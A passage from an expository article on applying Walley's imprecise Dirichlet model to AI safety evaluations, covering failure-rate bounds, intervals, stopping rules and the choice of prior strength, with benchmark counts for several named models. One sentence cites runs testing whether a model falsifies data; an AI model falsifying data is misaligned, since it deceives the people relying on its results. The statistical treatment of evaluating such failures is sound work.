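| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0% to 1.1% | 0% to 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 | 2.2% to 3.3% | 0.3% to 7.8% |
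| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 3.3% to 4.4% | 0.7% to 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 8.8% to 9.9% | 3.9% to 16.8% |

With s = 1, the expectation bounds of two models tested on the same number of cases never overlap if their failure counts differ, because a single extra failure moves the range up by its full width. None of the four models' ranges overlap here (Gemini's and Claude's just touch), so reading them as error bars would make the test seem to have ranked all four models. The credible intervals show how weak the evidence for most of the ranking is. Gemini's and Claude's are almost the same, and even those for the best and worst results overlap slightly.

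Walley's theory treats the expectation bounds as betting rates and gives no guarantee of how often they contain the true rate, so none of this is a defect in the theory. Other researchers have wanted such a guarantee. Martin describes a standard that Thierry Denoeux proposed in 2006 for predictions of the next observation, which requires every lower bound to be no higher than the true probability in at least 95% of samples (or another chosen share). With two outcomes, the range must therefore contain the true failure rate in at least 95% of tests. In the example above, the IDM's expectation bounds contain it in 19%.

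Denoeux's own method starts from a confidence region for the rate. For 3 failures in 90, the formula in Martin's lecture gives bounds of 1.1% and 9.3% on the probability that the next case fails. These wider bounds make decisions harder because, if a failure costs $1,000, they don't settle whether to pay for a check at any fee between $11 and $93. The IDM with s = 1 leaves this unsettled only between $33 and $44. It therefore makes sense to use the IDM's narrow bounds for decisions and a wider interval to describe the rate.

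### A range for the failure rate

The widest credible interval is such a range. To find it, recall that the prior with mean t leads to the posterior Beta(x + st, n − x + s(1 − t)). Raising t turns imaginary passes into imaginary failures, which shifts the whole posterior toward higher rates, so all its percentiles rise. The lowest lower limit therefore comes from t approaching 0, and the highest upper limit from t approaching 1. The two extreme posteriors are

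for the lower limit: Beta(x, n − x + s)  for the upper limit: Beta(x + s, n − x)

For 3 failures in 90 with s = 1, the model's two extreme posterior distributions are Beta(3, 88) and Beta(4, 87). The 95% interval runs from 0.7%, below which Beta(3, 88) has 2.5% of its probability, to 9.4%, above which Beta(4, 87) has 2.5%. In Excel, these limits are BETA.INV(0.025, 3, 88) and BETA.INV(0.975, 4, 87). With s = 2, the interval runs from 0.7% to 10.9%.

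Arroyo Gallego and colleagues report the same limits, 0.69% and 9.43%, as an "exact" confidence interval. The limits match because, with s = 1, the widest credible interval is the same as the Clopper–Pearson interval.

When a test has no failures, the lower limit is 0, because the posterior concentrates at a failure rate of zero as t approaches 0. For GPT-5.6 Terra's 0 failures in 90, the upper limit is 4.0% with s = 1 and 6.0% with s = 2.

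Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, defines a 95% credible set as a set with posterior probability of at least 95% under every prior in the model. The widest credible interval slightly exceeds this minimum. In the example, it contains about 97% of each extreme posterior, because each end of the interval cuts off much less of one posterior than of the other.

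A shorter interval can therefore still meet Walley's definition. Hutter illustrates this with bell curves of standard deviation 1 centred anywhere between −1 and 1. Together, the curves' 95% intervals stretch from about −3 to 3, but the range from −2.65 to 2.65 holds at least 95% of every curve. For 3 failures in 90 with s = 1, the interval from 0.8% to 8.6% holds 95% of both extreme posteriors.

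Walley's papers contain both kinds of interval. For one success in six trials, the 1996 marble analysis gives the shorter kind, 0.8% to 58%, while the 2002 paper leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end and gets 0.4% to 64%. Either is legitimate, but a report should state which it uses. The interval that leaves out the same probability at each end is easier for readers to reproduce.

Many safety claims need only an upper limit, such as "the model fails on at most 5% of cases". For a 95% limit, the tester can then put all of the excluded 5% probability above the limit. Hutter points out that for one-sided intervals, the limit from the most extreme prior can't be improved on. With s = 1, the one-sided 95% limit is 8.4% after 3 failures in 90 cases. After 0 failures in 100 it is 2.95%, compared with 3.6% for the upper end of the two-sided interval. Readers who compare upper limits from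 different reports need to know whether each comes from a one-sided or two-sided interval.

### The probability that the rate is below a threshold

A reader may want the probability that the failure rate is below a threshold, such as the 5% a company might require before releasing a product. Each posterior in the set gives its own probability, which falls as t rises, so the extreme posteriors again give the bounds.

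With s = 1 there is a way to find the bounds without using beta distributions. Let c be the threshold. Bernard gives these formulas for the probability that the failure rate is at most c:

lower: the chance of more than x failures in n cases, if the rate were exactly c

upper: the chance of x or more failures in n cases, if the rate were exactly c

The formulas differ only in whether they count a result of exactly x failures. The gap between the bounds is therefore the chance of getting exactly the observed result at the threshold rate. For 3 failures in 90, the bounds are as follows:

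| Threshold | Lower probability that the rate is below it | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| 3% | 28% | 51% |
| 5% | 66% | 83% |
| 10% | 98.3% | 99.5% |

In the table, the lower probability that Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate is below 5% is only 66%, even though the expectation bounds, 3.3% and 4.4%, are both under 5%. Walley's rule for inference is to accept a claim when its lower probability reaches a chosen level. At a level of 95%, the test supports the claim that the rate is below 10%, but not that it is below 5%. The lower probability reaches 95% at a threshold of 8.4%, which matches the earlier one-sided limit because both calculations use the same posterior.

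The gap between the bounds depends heavily on the threshold. In the table it is 22 percentage points at 3% and about 1 point at 10%. The gap between the lower and upper expectation, by contrast, depends only on n and s. Bernard uses this to dispute a common claim, that all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions once there is enough data. The counterexample is a test with 0 failures in 100 and a threshold of 1 in 1,000. If the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a clean test would have a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, so the gap between the bounds is 90.5 percentage points. The upper probability that the rate is at or below the threshold is 1, and the lower probability is

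1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.095

(Bernard's slide prints 0 and 0.905, which are the bounds for the opposite claim, that the rate is above 1 in 1,000.)

With s = 2, the lower probability is even smaller, about 0.005. With s = 1, the tester would need about 3,000 cases without a failure to raise the lower probability to 0.95.

The upper probability is easy to abuse. After any test with no failures, however short, the upper probability that the failure rate is below any positive threshold is 1. After a single passed case, a developer could truthfully report that "the probability that the failure rate is below one in a million is up to 100%". A favourable claim about safety should always come with its lower probability, which in this example is one in a million.

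### The chance of a run without failures

For some systems, a single failure is so serious that the average failure rate matters less than whether any failure happens. An operator might ask how likely the model is to get through the next m cases without a failure.

After a test with no failures, the lower probability has a simple form. With s = 1, the most pessimistic posterior counts the one imaginary observation as a failure. The probability that the next case passes is then n/(n + 1). If it does pass, there are n + 1 clean cases, so the probability for the case after that is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and so on. When we multiply m of these fractions, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving

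n/(n + m)

The upper probability is 1, since the most optimistic priors expect almost no failures.

With s = 1, the lower probability that 100 clean cases will be followed by another 100 is 0.5. It falls to 0.09 for the next 1,000 cases and to about 0.01 for the next 10,000. To keep the lower probability at 95% or more, a forecast from n clean tests can cover at most n/19 further cases, so 100 clean tests support a forecast for only the next five. Forecasting 10,000 clean cases at that level would require 190,000 clean tests, and the forecast would hold only if those cases came from the same source as the tests. With s = 2, the lower probability of another 100 clean cases after the first 100 falls to 0.25.

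After 100 clean cases with s = 1, the lower bound on the probability that the next 100 cases all pass is 50%. Calculating this forecast from the upper expectation of 1/101 gives (100/101)¹⁰⁰, or 37%, which is too low. For the next 10,000 cases, the correct bound is about 1%, but the same method gives a probability with more than forty zeros after the decimal point. The method is wrong because it assumes the failure rate is known to be about 1%. The rate is unknown, and each further pass is evidence that it is lower, which makes the next pass more likely.

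If the test did find failures, the same method works with the extreme posteriors for that result, and the upper probability is no longer 1. Bernard gives general formulas for any number of future failures. After 3 failures in 90, with s = 1, the probability that another 90 cases produce no failures is between 6% and 12%. A second test with no failures would be mildly surprising, but it wouldn't show on its own that someone had fixed the model.

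### Choosing an output

A report with room for only one interval should give the widest credible interval. Readers tend to take any unlabelled range as a statement about the true rate, and this is the output for which that reading is right. The report should also give x, n and s, so that readers with other questions can calculate the other outputs themselves. The table uses s = 1 throughout:

| What the reader wants to know | Output to use | 3 failures in 90 | 0 failures in 100 |
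|---|---|---|---|
| Is it worth paying to check the next answer? | Lower and upper expectation | 3.3% to 4.4% | 0% to 1.0% |
| How low or high could the failure rate be? | Widest 95% credible interval | 0.7% to 9.4% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Is the failure rate below 1%? | Bounds on the probability that it is | 1.3% to 6.2% | 63% to 100% |
| Will the next 100 cases all pass? | Bounds on the probability that they do | 4.9% to 10.4% | 50% to 100% |

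## How does it compare with confidence intervals and single-prior intervals?

With s = 1, the IDM's widest credible interval matches the Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for every possible test result, which limits how much the model can add to an ordinary confidence interval.

### Why the limits are the same

The confidence interval that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934 contains every failure rate that fits the test result reasonably well. The 95% interval excludes a rate as too high if it would produce x or fewer failures less than 2.5% of the time, and as too low if it would produce x or more failures that rarely.

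This definition mentions only binomial probabilities, but we can see where beta distributions come in by picturing each test case as a ball that lands at a uniformly random point on a line from 0 to 1. The language model fails the case if the ball lands to the left of θ. This happens with probability θ, so the picture is the binomial model in another form.

Now number the n balls from left to right. There are at most x failures exactly when ball x + 1 lies to the right of θ. The position of that ball follows the distribution Beta(x + 1, n − x), a standard result about random points on a line. Therefore

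P(at most x failures, given θ) = P(Beta(x + 1, n − x) is above θ)

The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the θ at which the probability of x or fewer failures in n trials is 2.5%. That probability equals the probability that a Beta(x + 1, n − x) variable exceeds θ. This beta distribution is the IDM's most pessimistic posterior for s = 1, so the two upper limits are equal. The lower limits match for the same reason. The probability of x or more failures equals the probability that a Beta(x, n − x + 1) variable is below θ, and that distribution is the IDM's most optimistic posterior.

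For a single failure rate, the IDM with s = 1 gives the same interval as the Clopper-Pearson method, which was published in 1934, 62 years before Walley's model.

With no failures, the one-sided 95% limit solves (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 100 clean cases it gives a limit of 3%, close to the exact 2.95%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean cases. For the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the 3 becomes 3.7.

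### How statisticians found the connection

Bernard traces the IDM's connection with confidence limits to a 1964 paper by Thatcher on predicting the results of future cases. Thatcher looked for a prior whose Bayesian limits would agree with confidence limits. The upper limits agree only if the prior has one imaginary failure and no imaginary passes, and the lower limits agree only if it has one imaginary pass and no imaginary failures, so no single prior matches both. Thatcher called this a "difficulty" and suggested that statisticians might overcome it by no longer insisting on a single prior. The two priors Thatcher found are the extremes of the IDM's set for s = 1.

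In 1996 Bernard made a similar comparison for tests of a hypothesis. In the earlier example of eight passes and two failures, the question was whether the pass rate is above 50%, and the p-value depended on when the tester had planned to stop. It also depends on a convention. The p-value adds up the probabilities of results better than the observed one, and statisticians can include the observed result itself, exclude it, or count half of it:

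| Plan | Observed result excluded | Half counted | Included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after ten cases | 1.1% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Stop at the eighth pass | 2.0% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| Stop at the second failure | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

A Bayesian would instead calculate the posterior probability that the pass rate is 50% or less. It is 2.0% under Haldane's prior, 2.6% under Jeffreys' and 3.3% under the uniform prior. The IDM's bounds for s = 1 are 1.1% and 5.5%, so all twelve answers lie within them. Bernard proved that this holds for any counts and any threshold.

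The uniform prior adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary pass. This gives it a strength of 2, so it isn't in the IDM's set for s = 1, but its result still falls inside the bounds. Imaginary failures shift a posterior toward higher failure rates, and imaginary passes shift it toward lower ones. The most pessimistic posterior in the set has one imaginary failure and no imaginary passes, so no prior with at most one of each can produce a more pessimistic one. The same argument applies to the lower bound.

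The IDM also matches a classical method for comparing two models, Fisher's exact test. The test takes the total number of failures as given and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven between the models would be by chance. Walley notes that if the IDM with s = 1 is applied to each model separately, the upper probability that the apparently worse model is really no worse equals the test's one-sided p-value.

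PresenceBench found no failures in 90 cases for GPT-5.6 Terra and 8 in 90 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the upper probability that DeepSeek's failure rate is no higher than Terra's is 0.3%. Yet the widest 95% credible intervals for the two models overlap slightly. Hariri and colleagues treat a gap between models as meaningful when their credible intervals, calculated from a single prior, don't overlap. Applied to IDM intervals, that rule would miss this clear difference, so it is better to compare the models directly. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with 3 and 2 failures, the probability that Claude's rate is higher lies between 50% and 82%, so we can't tell much about which model fails more often.

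### When the tester decides to stop

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee assumes that the tester fixed the number of cases in advance, but testers often don't. For example, a red team may stop at the first serious failure.

Walley (2002) proves that the s = 1 intervals keep their coverage under a wide range of plans for when to stop testing, which he calls monotone stopping rules. A rule is monotone if a tester who would stop at some number of passes and failures would also stop at any result with at least as many of both. Examples are stopping after 100 cases, stopping at the first failure, and stopping at whichever of the two comes first.

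The proof compares the actual plan with a test of fixed size. Suppose a test ends with x failures in n cases. Under a monotone rule, a repetition can give equally strong evidence of a high failure rate only if at least x of its first n cases are failures. (A repetition that stops earlier is treated as if it continued to n cases.) The chance of a misleading result is therefore no greater than in a fixed test of n cases. Among monotone rules, the fixed-size plan gives the lowest coverage.

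Suppose a tester plans to stop at the first failure, which comes on case 100. The IDM with s = 1 gives a 95% interval from 0.025% to 5.4%, regardless of this plan. A confidence interval designed for the plan runs from 0.025% to 3.7%. The IDM's interval is wider than necessary, but its coverage is at least 95%.

The theorem covers one-sided intervals and equal-tailed intervals, which leave out the same probability at each end. It doesn't cover the shorter intervals that also satisfy Walley's definition of a credible set, which is a good reason to report equal-tailed ones.

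It also doesn't cover a tester who continues until the result looks good. Suppose a developer wants a 95% upper limit below 5%. Testing 59 cases with no failures is enough. If there is a failure, the developer extends the test to 93 cases, which can include one failure, and if there is a second, to 124, which can include two. This rule isn't monotone, because the developer would stop at 59 passes and no failures but not at 59 passes and one failure.

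If the true rate is exactly 5%, the first attempt wrongly produces a limit below 5% in 4.8% of tests. Allowing a second attempt raises this error rate to 7.5%, and allowing a third raises it to 9.3%, almost twice the 5% maximum for a 95% limit.

The IDM obeys the likelihood principle, so it gives the same bounds whatever rule the developer used to decide when to stop testing. Statisticians still disagree about whether this is a virtue. *Error statistics doesn't blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025) describes the dispute as one about whether a method's error rates still matter as evidence once the data are in, as frequentists hold and Bayesians deny. The standard test case is stopping when the result looks good. A reader of a developer's safety report has a practical reason to side with the frequentists, since the developer benefits from a low upper limit on the failure rate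 and controls when testing stops. The report should therefore state the stopping rule.

Walley also describes methods whose coverage holds under every stopping rule. One of them divides each failure rate's likelihood by the average likelihood over a prior, and keeps the rate if the ratio is above 0.05. With a uniform prior, 100 clean cases give an upper limit of 7.3% instead of 2.95%. The developer would need 158 clean cases instead of 59 to get the limit below 5%. Walley acknowledges that such methods may seem too cautious for most practical problems, and recommends the s = 1 model as a compromise for pass-or-fail data.

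### How other intervals perform in simulations

If an interval method's coverage never falls below 95%, its intervals are wider than they need to be on average. Failures come in whole numbers, so a method can't achieve exactly 95% coverage at every true failure rate, and one that never goes below 95% is usually above it. Bowyer and colleagues recommend against Clopper–Pearson for this reason.

Their main simulation drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all. They counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy, and repeated the experiment five times. At 100 questions, the quick formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test results, also fell short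 of 95%.

Two methods came close to the stated level even on small tests. One was the credible interval from a uniform prior. The other was an interval that Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, which keeps every θ that satisfies

|x/n − θ| ≤ 1.96 · √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

The quick formula calculates the square root from the observed share x/n, while Wilson's calculates it from each candidate rate θ. Wilson's interval therefore doesn't shrink to zero width when a test has no failures. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or the uniform-prior interval.

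Here are the 95% intervals for three results, with Jeffreys' prior added:

| Method | 0 in 100 | 3 in 90 | 5 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick formula | 0% to 0% | −0.4% to 7.0% | 19% to 81% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 1.1% to 9.3% | 24% to 76% |
| Uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 1.2% to 9.3% | 23% to 77% |
| Jeffreys' prior | 0.0005% to 2.5% | 0.9% to 8.6% | 22% to 78% |
| Clopper–Pearson (IDM, s = 1) | 0% to 3.6% | 0.7% to 9.4% | 19% to 81% |

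For 5 failures in 10, the Clopper–Pearson interval is clearly wider than Wilson's. For 3 in 90, almost all the extra width is at the lower end, and the upper limits differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. For 0 in 100, Clopper–Pearson's upper limit is slightly lower than Wilson's. A safety report mostly needs the upper limit, so the complaint that Clopper–Pearson intervals are too wide hardly applies to such a report.

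Bowyer and colleagues point out that Clopper–Pearson is equivalent to the credible interval with the uniform prior removed. More exactly, the upper limit drops only the prior's imaginary pass, and the lower limit drops only its imaginary failure. The credible interval is narrower because it keeps both at each limit.

### What happens when failures are rare

The main simulation favours the uniform prior by design. If true rates are drawn from a prior, 95% credible intervals calculated with the same prior will contain them 95% of the time on average, whatever the size of the test. But coverage can still be poor at some rates, and only about 2% of uniform draws are failure rates below 2%, so rates that low have little effect on the average.

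In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues check what happens when the prior is wrong. They draw accuracies from three narrower distributions, centred on 50%, 83% and 17%, and also fix the accuracy at 50%, 80% and 95%. With the narrower distributions, the uniform-prior intervals are too wide on small tests, but this problem soon diminishes as the tests get larger. None of the fixed accuracies corresponds to a failure rate below 5%, so the appendix doesn't cover the rates that matter most in safety tests.

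For those rates we can calculate coverage exactly. For each possible number of failures, we check whether the resulting interval contains the true rate, and add up the binomial probabilities of the results for which it does. With 100 cases and two-sided 95% intervals, coverage is:

| True failure rate | Quick formula | Wilson | Uniform prior | Jeffreys' prior | Clopper–Pearson (IDM, s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
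| 5% | 87.7% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 93.5% | 98.3% |
| 2% | 86.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 0.2% | 18.1% | 98.3% | 81.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The quick formula performs badly at low failure rates because most tests then have no failures, and it gives those tests an interval of 0% to 0%.

The uniform prior's interval has zero coverage at a true rate of 0.01% because it leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. With no failures in 100 cases, the interval starts at 0.025%, already above the true rate, and any failures raise that lower limit. The code that Bowyer and colleagues provide for a single model calculates this kind of interval. An easy fix is to start the interval at zero when a test has no failures and put all of the excluded probability above the upper limit.

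Wilson's interval has a smaller problem of the same kind. At a true rate of 0.17%, about one test in six has at least one failure, and a single failure in 100 lifts the lower limit above 0.17%, so coverage is only 84%.

In all these cases except the quick formula's, the interval is too high, so it makes the model look worse than it is. For a safety claim the opposite error matters more, and one-sided upper limits show it best. After 100 clean cases, the 95% upper limits are:

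| Method | Upper limit | Chance of a clean test at a rate just above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys' prior | 1.90% | 14.7% |
| Wilson | 2.63% | 6.9% |
| Uniform prior | 2.92% | 5.2% |
| Clopper–Pearson (IDM, s = 1) | 2.95% | 5.0% |

If a model's true failure rate is 2%, it has a 13% chance of passing 100 cases in a row. Each time it does, the upper limit from Jeffreys' prior is below the true rate, so a limit with a stated error rate of 5% errs in 13% of tests. Jeffreys' prior does well on average across many rates, but a developer is testing one model with one true rate, and at that rate the limit can err more often than stated.

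The uniform prior's upper limit is almost as safe as Clopper–Pearson's. When a test finds no failures, it equals the Clopper–Pearson limit for a failure-free test with one more case. So the advice from Bowyer and colleagues is sound for comparing models with middling scores on small benchmarks, and it does little harm to upper limits for rare failures if the tester chooses the uniform prior. For a two-sided interval on a rare failure, Clopper–Pearson is the better choice because the other intervals' coverage can fall well below the stated level.

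### The same bounds without any prior

For s = 1, the IDM's bounds on the next case, x/(n + 1) and (x + 1)/(n + 1), can also be derived without priors. Coolen (1998), in *Low structure imprecise predictive inference for Bayes' problem*, started from a picture like Thomas Bayes's, in which balls land at random on a table.

The n balls divide the line into n + 1 gaps. Coolen adopts Bruce Hill's assumption that the next ball is equally likely to land in any of them. The x gaps to the left of ball x are on the failure side of θ, and the n − x gaps to the right of ball x + 1 are on the pass side. The remaining gap contains θ, so a ball that lands there could be a failure or a pass. Counting that gap as a pass gives the lower bound, and counting it as a failure gives the upper bound.

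This approach is called nonparametric predictive inference. Coolen and Augustin extend it to several categories with a probability wheel, which gives slightly different numbers because n points divide a circle into n gaps instead of n + 1. With two categories on a line, the approach also matches the IDM with s = 1 when forecasting more than one case. Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner, in *Nonparametric predictive comparison of proportions*, give a formula for the chance of failures in m further cases. After n cases without a failure, the upper probability of at least one failure in the next m is m/(n + m), so the lower probability of none is n/(n + m), as in the IDM.

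Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner use the method to compare groups by their future results instead of their unknown rates. In one example, 43 of 181 infants died after heart surgery at one hospital and 67 of 740 at another. If each hospital operates on one more infant, the probability that the first has more deaths is only about 22%, because both infants will probably survive. If each operates on 50 more, the probability is about 96%. Similarly, DeepSeek almost certainly has a higher failure rate than Terra on the PresenceBench cases, but the chance that DeepSeek fails and Terra passes on their next case is only 9% to 10%.

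The method still assumes that past and future cases are alike, which statisticians call exchangeability. Coolen (2005), in *On Nonparametric Predictive Inference and Objective Bayesianism*, argues that people should judge this assumption after seeing the data. Suppose 1,000 spins of a coin give 416 heads followed by 584 tails. Nobody who saw that order would treat spin 1,001 as another draw from the same process, even though the counts alone suggest a fairly ordinary coin. A tester should make the same check if a model's failures all come late in a test.

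Other researchers have reached the same answer by different methods. In a published exchange of letters, de Cooman (2014) told the risk analyst Scott Ferson that Ferson's "confidence boxes" resembled Walley's formulas. Ferson replied that the two were identical in form for a binomial rate, and credited Walley, Arthur Dempster and, in a sense, Clopper and Pearson with finding the answer first.

Dempster's 1966 version still treats the balls' positions as random after the test, when the tester knows how many fell to the left of θ but not where they landed. The unknown rate then lies between ball x and ball x + 1. Lawrence, Murph and colleagues (2024), in *A New Method for Multinomial Inference Using Dempster-Shafer Theory*, describe treating the positions as still random as "continuing to believe" the original distribution. They consider Dempster's method perhaps the best available for a binomial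 rate because its intervals have good coverage.

### What the IDM adds to the 1934 interval

If so many methods give the same numbers, a tester might reasonably skip the set of priors. Ferson makes this objection in the letters, pointing out that the IDM requires beta priors and a choice of s, while confidence boxes require neither. The objection is right for a report that gives only one interval for one failure rate, because the tester can calculate Clopper–Pearson limits without using the IDM.

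The IDM does change what a reader may conclude from those limits. Anyone whose prior is a beta distribution with at most one imaginary failure and at most one imaginary pass will give the Clopper–Pearson interval at least a 95% posterior probability of containing the failure rate. People often misread 95% confidence intervals this way, but for these readers the interpretation is correct.

The interval can be badly wrong for readers with stronger prior opinions. Suppose a reader's experience with similar models is equivalent to 100 earlier cases with 10 failures. After a new test with 0 failures in 100, the two-sided interval runs from 0% to 3.6%, but this reader's posterior probability that the rate is in that range is only 19%. The report should present the interval as what someone who started with almost no information would conclude from the new test.

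The IDM also makes p-values easier to interpret. People often read a p-value as the probability that the tested hypothesis is true. Walley shows that for a one-sided hypothesis about a failure rate, the p-value from a fixed-size test is the hypothesis's upper probability under the IDM with s = 1. So if a test of "the failure rate is at least 5%" gives a p-value of 3%, a reader with a weak prior can conclude that the probability of that hypothesis is at most 3%.

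The IDM can also answer questions that the other methods can't. Nonparametric predictive inference deals only with future cases, so it can't give a probability that the failure rate is below 1%. Coolen and Augustin acknowledge that the IDM supports a much wider range of conclusions than their own method and makes it easy to include prior knowledge, which the Clopper–Pearson formula can't use.

The coverage guarantee holds when s is 1 or more, since larger values only widen the interval, but it fails for smaller values. Bernard regards this as a strong argument for never setting s below 1.

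## How should the prior strength s be chosen?

The coverage guarantee gives a minimum for s but no maximum. Walley designed the model for people who can't defend any single prior, yet they still have to pick a number for s. If the result depends heavily on s, they have only replaced an arbitrary choice of prior with an arbitrary choice of s.

### How much the choice matters

Raising s widens every range the model gives, because the extreme priors can then add more imaginary passes or failures. Bernard describes the ranges as nested, meaning that the range for a smaller s always lies inside the range for a larger one. The range shrinks to the answer from Haldane's prior as s approaches zero, and widens to the vacuous bounds as s grows without limit, because a model that allows every strength effectively includes every prior.

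Nesting makes a dispute over s easier to handle than a dispute over a single prior, because any bound that holds for a larger s also holds for a smaller one. If a tester using s = 2 finds that the expected failure rate is below 2% under every prior in the set, a tester using s = 1 must find the same from the same data. They can still disagree about how much caution is sensible.

After a test with no failures, however, the lower bound is 0 for every s. Only the upper bound is informative, and it depends heavily on s:

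| Test with no failures | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper expectation after 100 runs | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| One-sided upper 95% limit after 100 runs | 2.95% | 4.6% | 14.0% |
| Runs needed for an upper expectation of 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 1,998 | 9,990 |
| Runs needed for an upper 95% limit of 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,741 | 15,693 |

In Excel, BETA.INV(0.95, s, 100) gives the limits in the second row.

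Doubling s doubles the number of clean runs needed for a given upper expectation. Jeffreys' prior and the uniform prior also gave estimates that differed by a factor of two, so for clean tests the IDM hasn't removed the arbitrary choice. The 95% limit is less sensitive to s, since going from s = 1 to s = 10 multiplies the runs needed by about five instead of ten. This is another reason to report the limit. With 36 failures in 100 runs, the same change only raises the upper expectation from 36.6% to 41.8%.

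A tester can also calculate how large s would have to be before a claim would fail. After n clean runs, the upper expectation is below a threshold c as long as s is less than cn/(1 − c). For 100 clean runs and a threshold of 1%, the limit is 1.01, so the claim holds for s = 1 and fails for s = 2. For Apollo's 20,000 runs without falsified data and a threshold of 0.1%, the claim holds for any s up to 20. Readers who think that 1 or 2 is too small can then check whether a larger s would change the conclusion.

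### The arguments for 1 and for 2

According to Hutter, Walley suggested a value of s between 1 and 2. Bernard explains this choice as a compromise, since the resulting range of probabilities should be wide enough to include the answers of other reasonable methods but narrow enough to be useful.

A model with s = 1 includes Perks' prior for any number of categories. For pass-or-fail tests, its bounds also contain the frequentist answers, and its interval matches the Clopper–Pearson interval.

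One argument for s = 2 is that the uniform prior for two outcomes has a strength of 2, so the model's set of priors includes it only at that value. This argument is weak for a report on a failure rate, because the bounds for s = 1 already enclose the uniform prior's answers. They can miss them only for questions whose answer doesn't rise or fall steadily with the failure rate. For example, the uniform prior gives a probability of ⅔ that the first two cases have the same result, while every prior with s = 1 gives at least ¾.

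The better arguments for s = 2 come from problems with more than two outcomes. Suppose a grader scores each answer from 0 to 100 and the tester wants the long-run average score. A uniform prior over the 101 possible scores has a strength of 101, and under it the average is almost certainly between 44 and 56 before any data. If 100 answers then average 90, this prior gives an estimate of only 70. The IDM with s = 2 gives 88.2 to 90.2. Bernard shows that two imaginary scores, one at each end of the scale, are enough to give a flat prior for the average. The smallest s for which the IDM includes this prior is 2.

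Bernard's other example is a two-by-two table of 19 cases, such as 8 passes in 12 for one model and 2 in 7 for another. The one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 13.0% if it counts the observed table and 1.7% if it doesn't. If the tester treats the four cells as four categories of a single IDM, s = 1 gives a range of 2.5% to 8.8%, which contains neither p-value. With s = 2, the range is 1.5% to 14.4%, which contains both.

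In 2006 Bernard considered the choice of s unsettled, and listed a principle for setting its upper limit among the open problems. Such a principle would have to address the complaint that one failure in one case already gives a lower probability of ⅓ (with s = 2) or ½ (with s = 1) for another failure. Lowering that figure to 10% requires s = 9, but the upper expectation after 100 runs without a failure would then be 8.3%, which can seem far too cautious.

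For a single failure rate, s = 1 is the better default. It is the smallest value with guaranteed coverage, and the best arguments for s = 2 concern other kinds of data. The tester should choose s before seeing the results, since otherwise a developer could lower s to get a better bound. As Coolen and Augustin note, Walley also insisted that s shouldn't depend on how the data are divided into categories.

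### Which priors the model leaves out

A sceptical colleague who has tested several earlier versions of a language model might expect the new one to fail 20% of the time. If the colleague counts this experience as 50 test cases with 10 failures, the prior is Beta(10, 40). After 100 tests with no failures, the posterior is Beta(10, 140), with a mean of 6.7%. This is far above the upper expectations of 1.0% for s = 1 and 2.0% for s = 2.

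More clean runs won't close this gap in relative terms. After 10,000 clean runs, the sceptic expects a failure rate of 0.10%, which is still about five times the upper expectation for s = 2.

The model also leaves out confident optimists, although this doesn't show in a test with no failures, because the lower bound is then 0. After 5 failures in 100, someone with a prior of the same strength who expected a failure rate of 1% would estimate 3.7%, which is below the lower expectation of 4.9% for s = 2.

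The bounds enclose the estimate from a Beta(a, b) prior for every possible test result only if s is at least as large as both a and b. To include the sceptic's estimates, s would have to be 40, and the bounds after 100 runs without a failure would then be 0% and 29%. An s large enough to cover every strong opinion would make the bounds too wide to be of much use to other readers.

The "unknown prior" in the IDM has an unknown mean but a known, small strength, so it would be wrong to present the bounds as holding "whatever you believed beforehand". A sceptic with a stronger prior could reasonably reach an estimate outside the bounds, and may have better evidence than the new test provides.

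### Can an estimate fall too fast?

The sceptic has too much prior knowledge for the IDM. A different problem arises when a tester does put prior knowledge into the model by limiting the prior mean t but keeps s at 2. Matthias Troffaes, Gero Walter and Dana Kelly raise this problem in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*.

Troffaes and colleagues give the example of a system with four redundant components. An analyst has records of 36 failures: 35 affected one component, one affected two, and none affected three or four. Before seeing these records, the analyst expected 1.5% of failures to affect three components. With s = 2, the expected share falls to 0.08%, a nineteenth of what it was. Yet if the true share were 1.5%, a set of 36 failures would include no triple failure 58% of the time, so the records hardly contradict the analyst's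 expectation, but the estimate drops as if they did. Troffaes and colleagues call s = 2 "an excessively poor choice" here and conclude that the model's estimate falls too fast when a count is zero.

The shape of the prior explains the drop. With s = 2 and a mean of 1.5%, the prior for this share is Beta(0.03, 1.97). It puts 68% probability on a share below one in a million, and its mean is as high as 1.5% only because of a small probability of much larger shares. A few dozen failures with no triple among them make those larger shares implausible, so the mean falls sharply. The analyst intended a vague belief that triple failures are uncommon, but this prior represents a fairly strong belief that they almost never happen.

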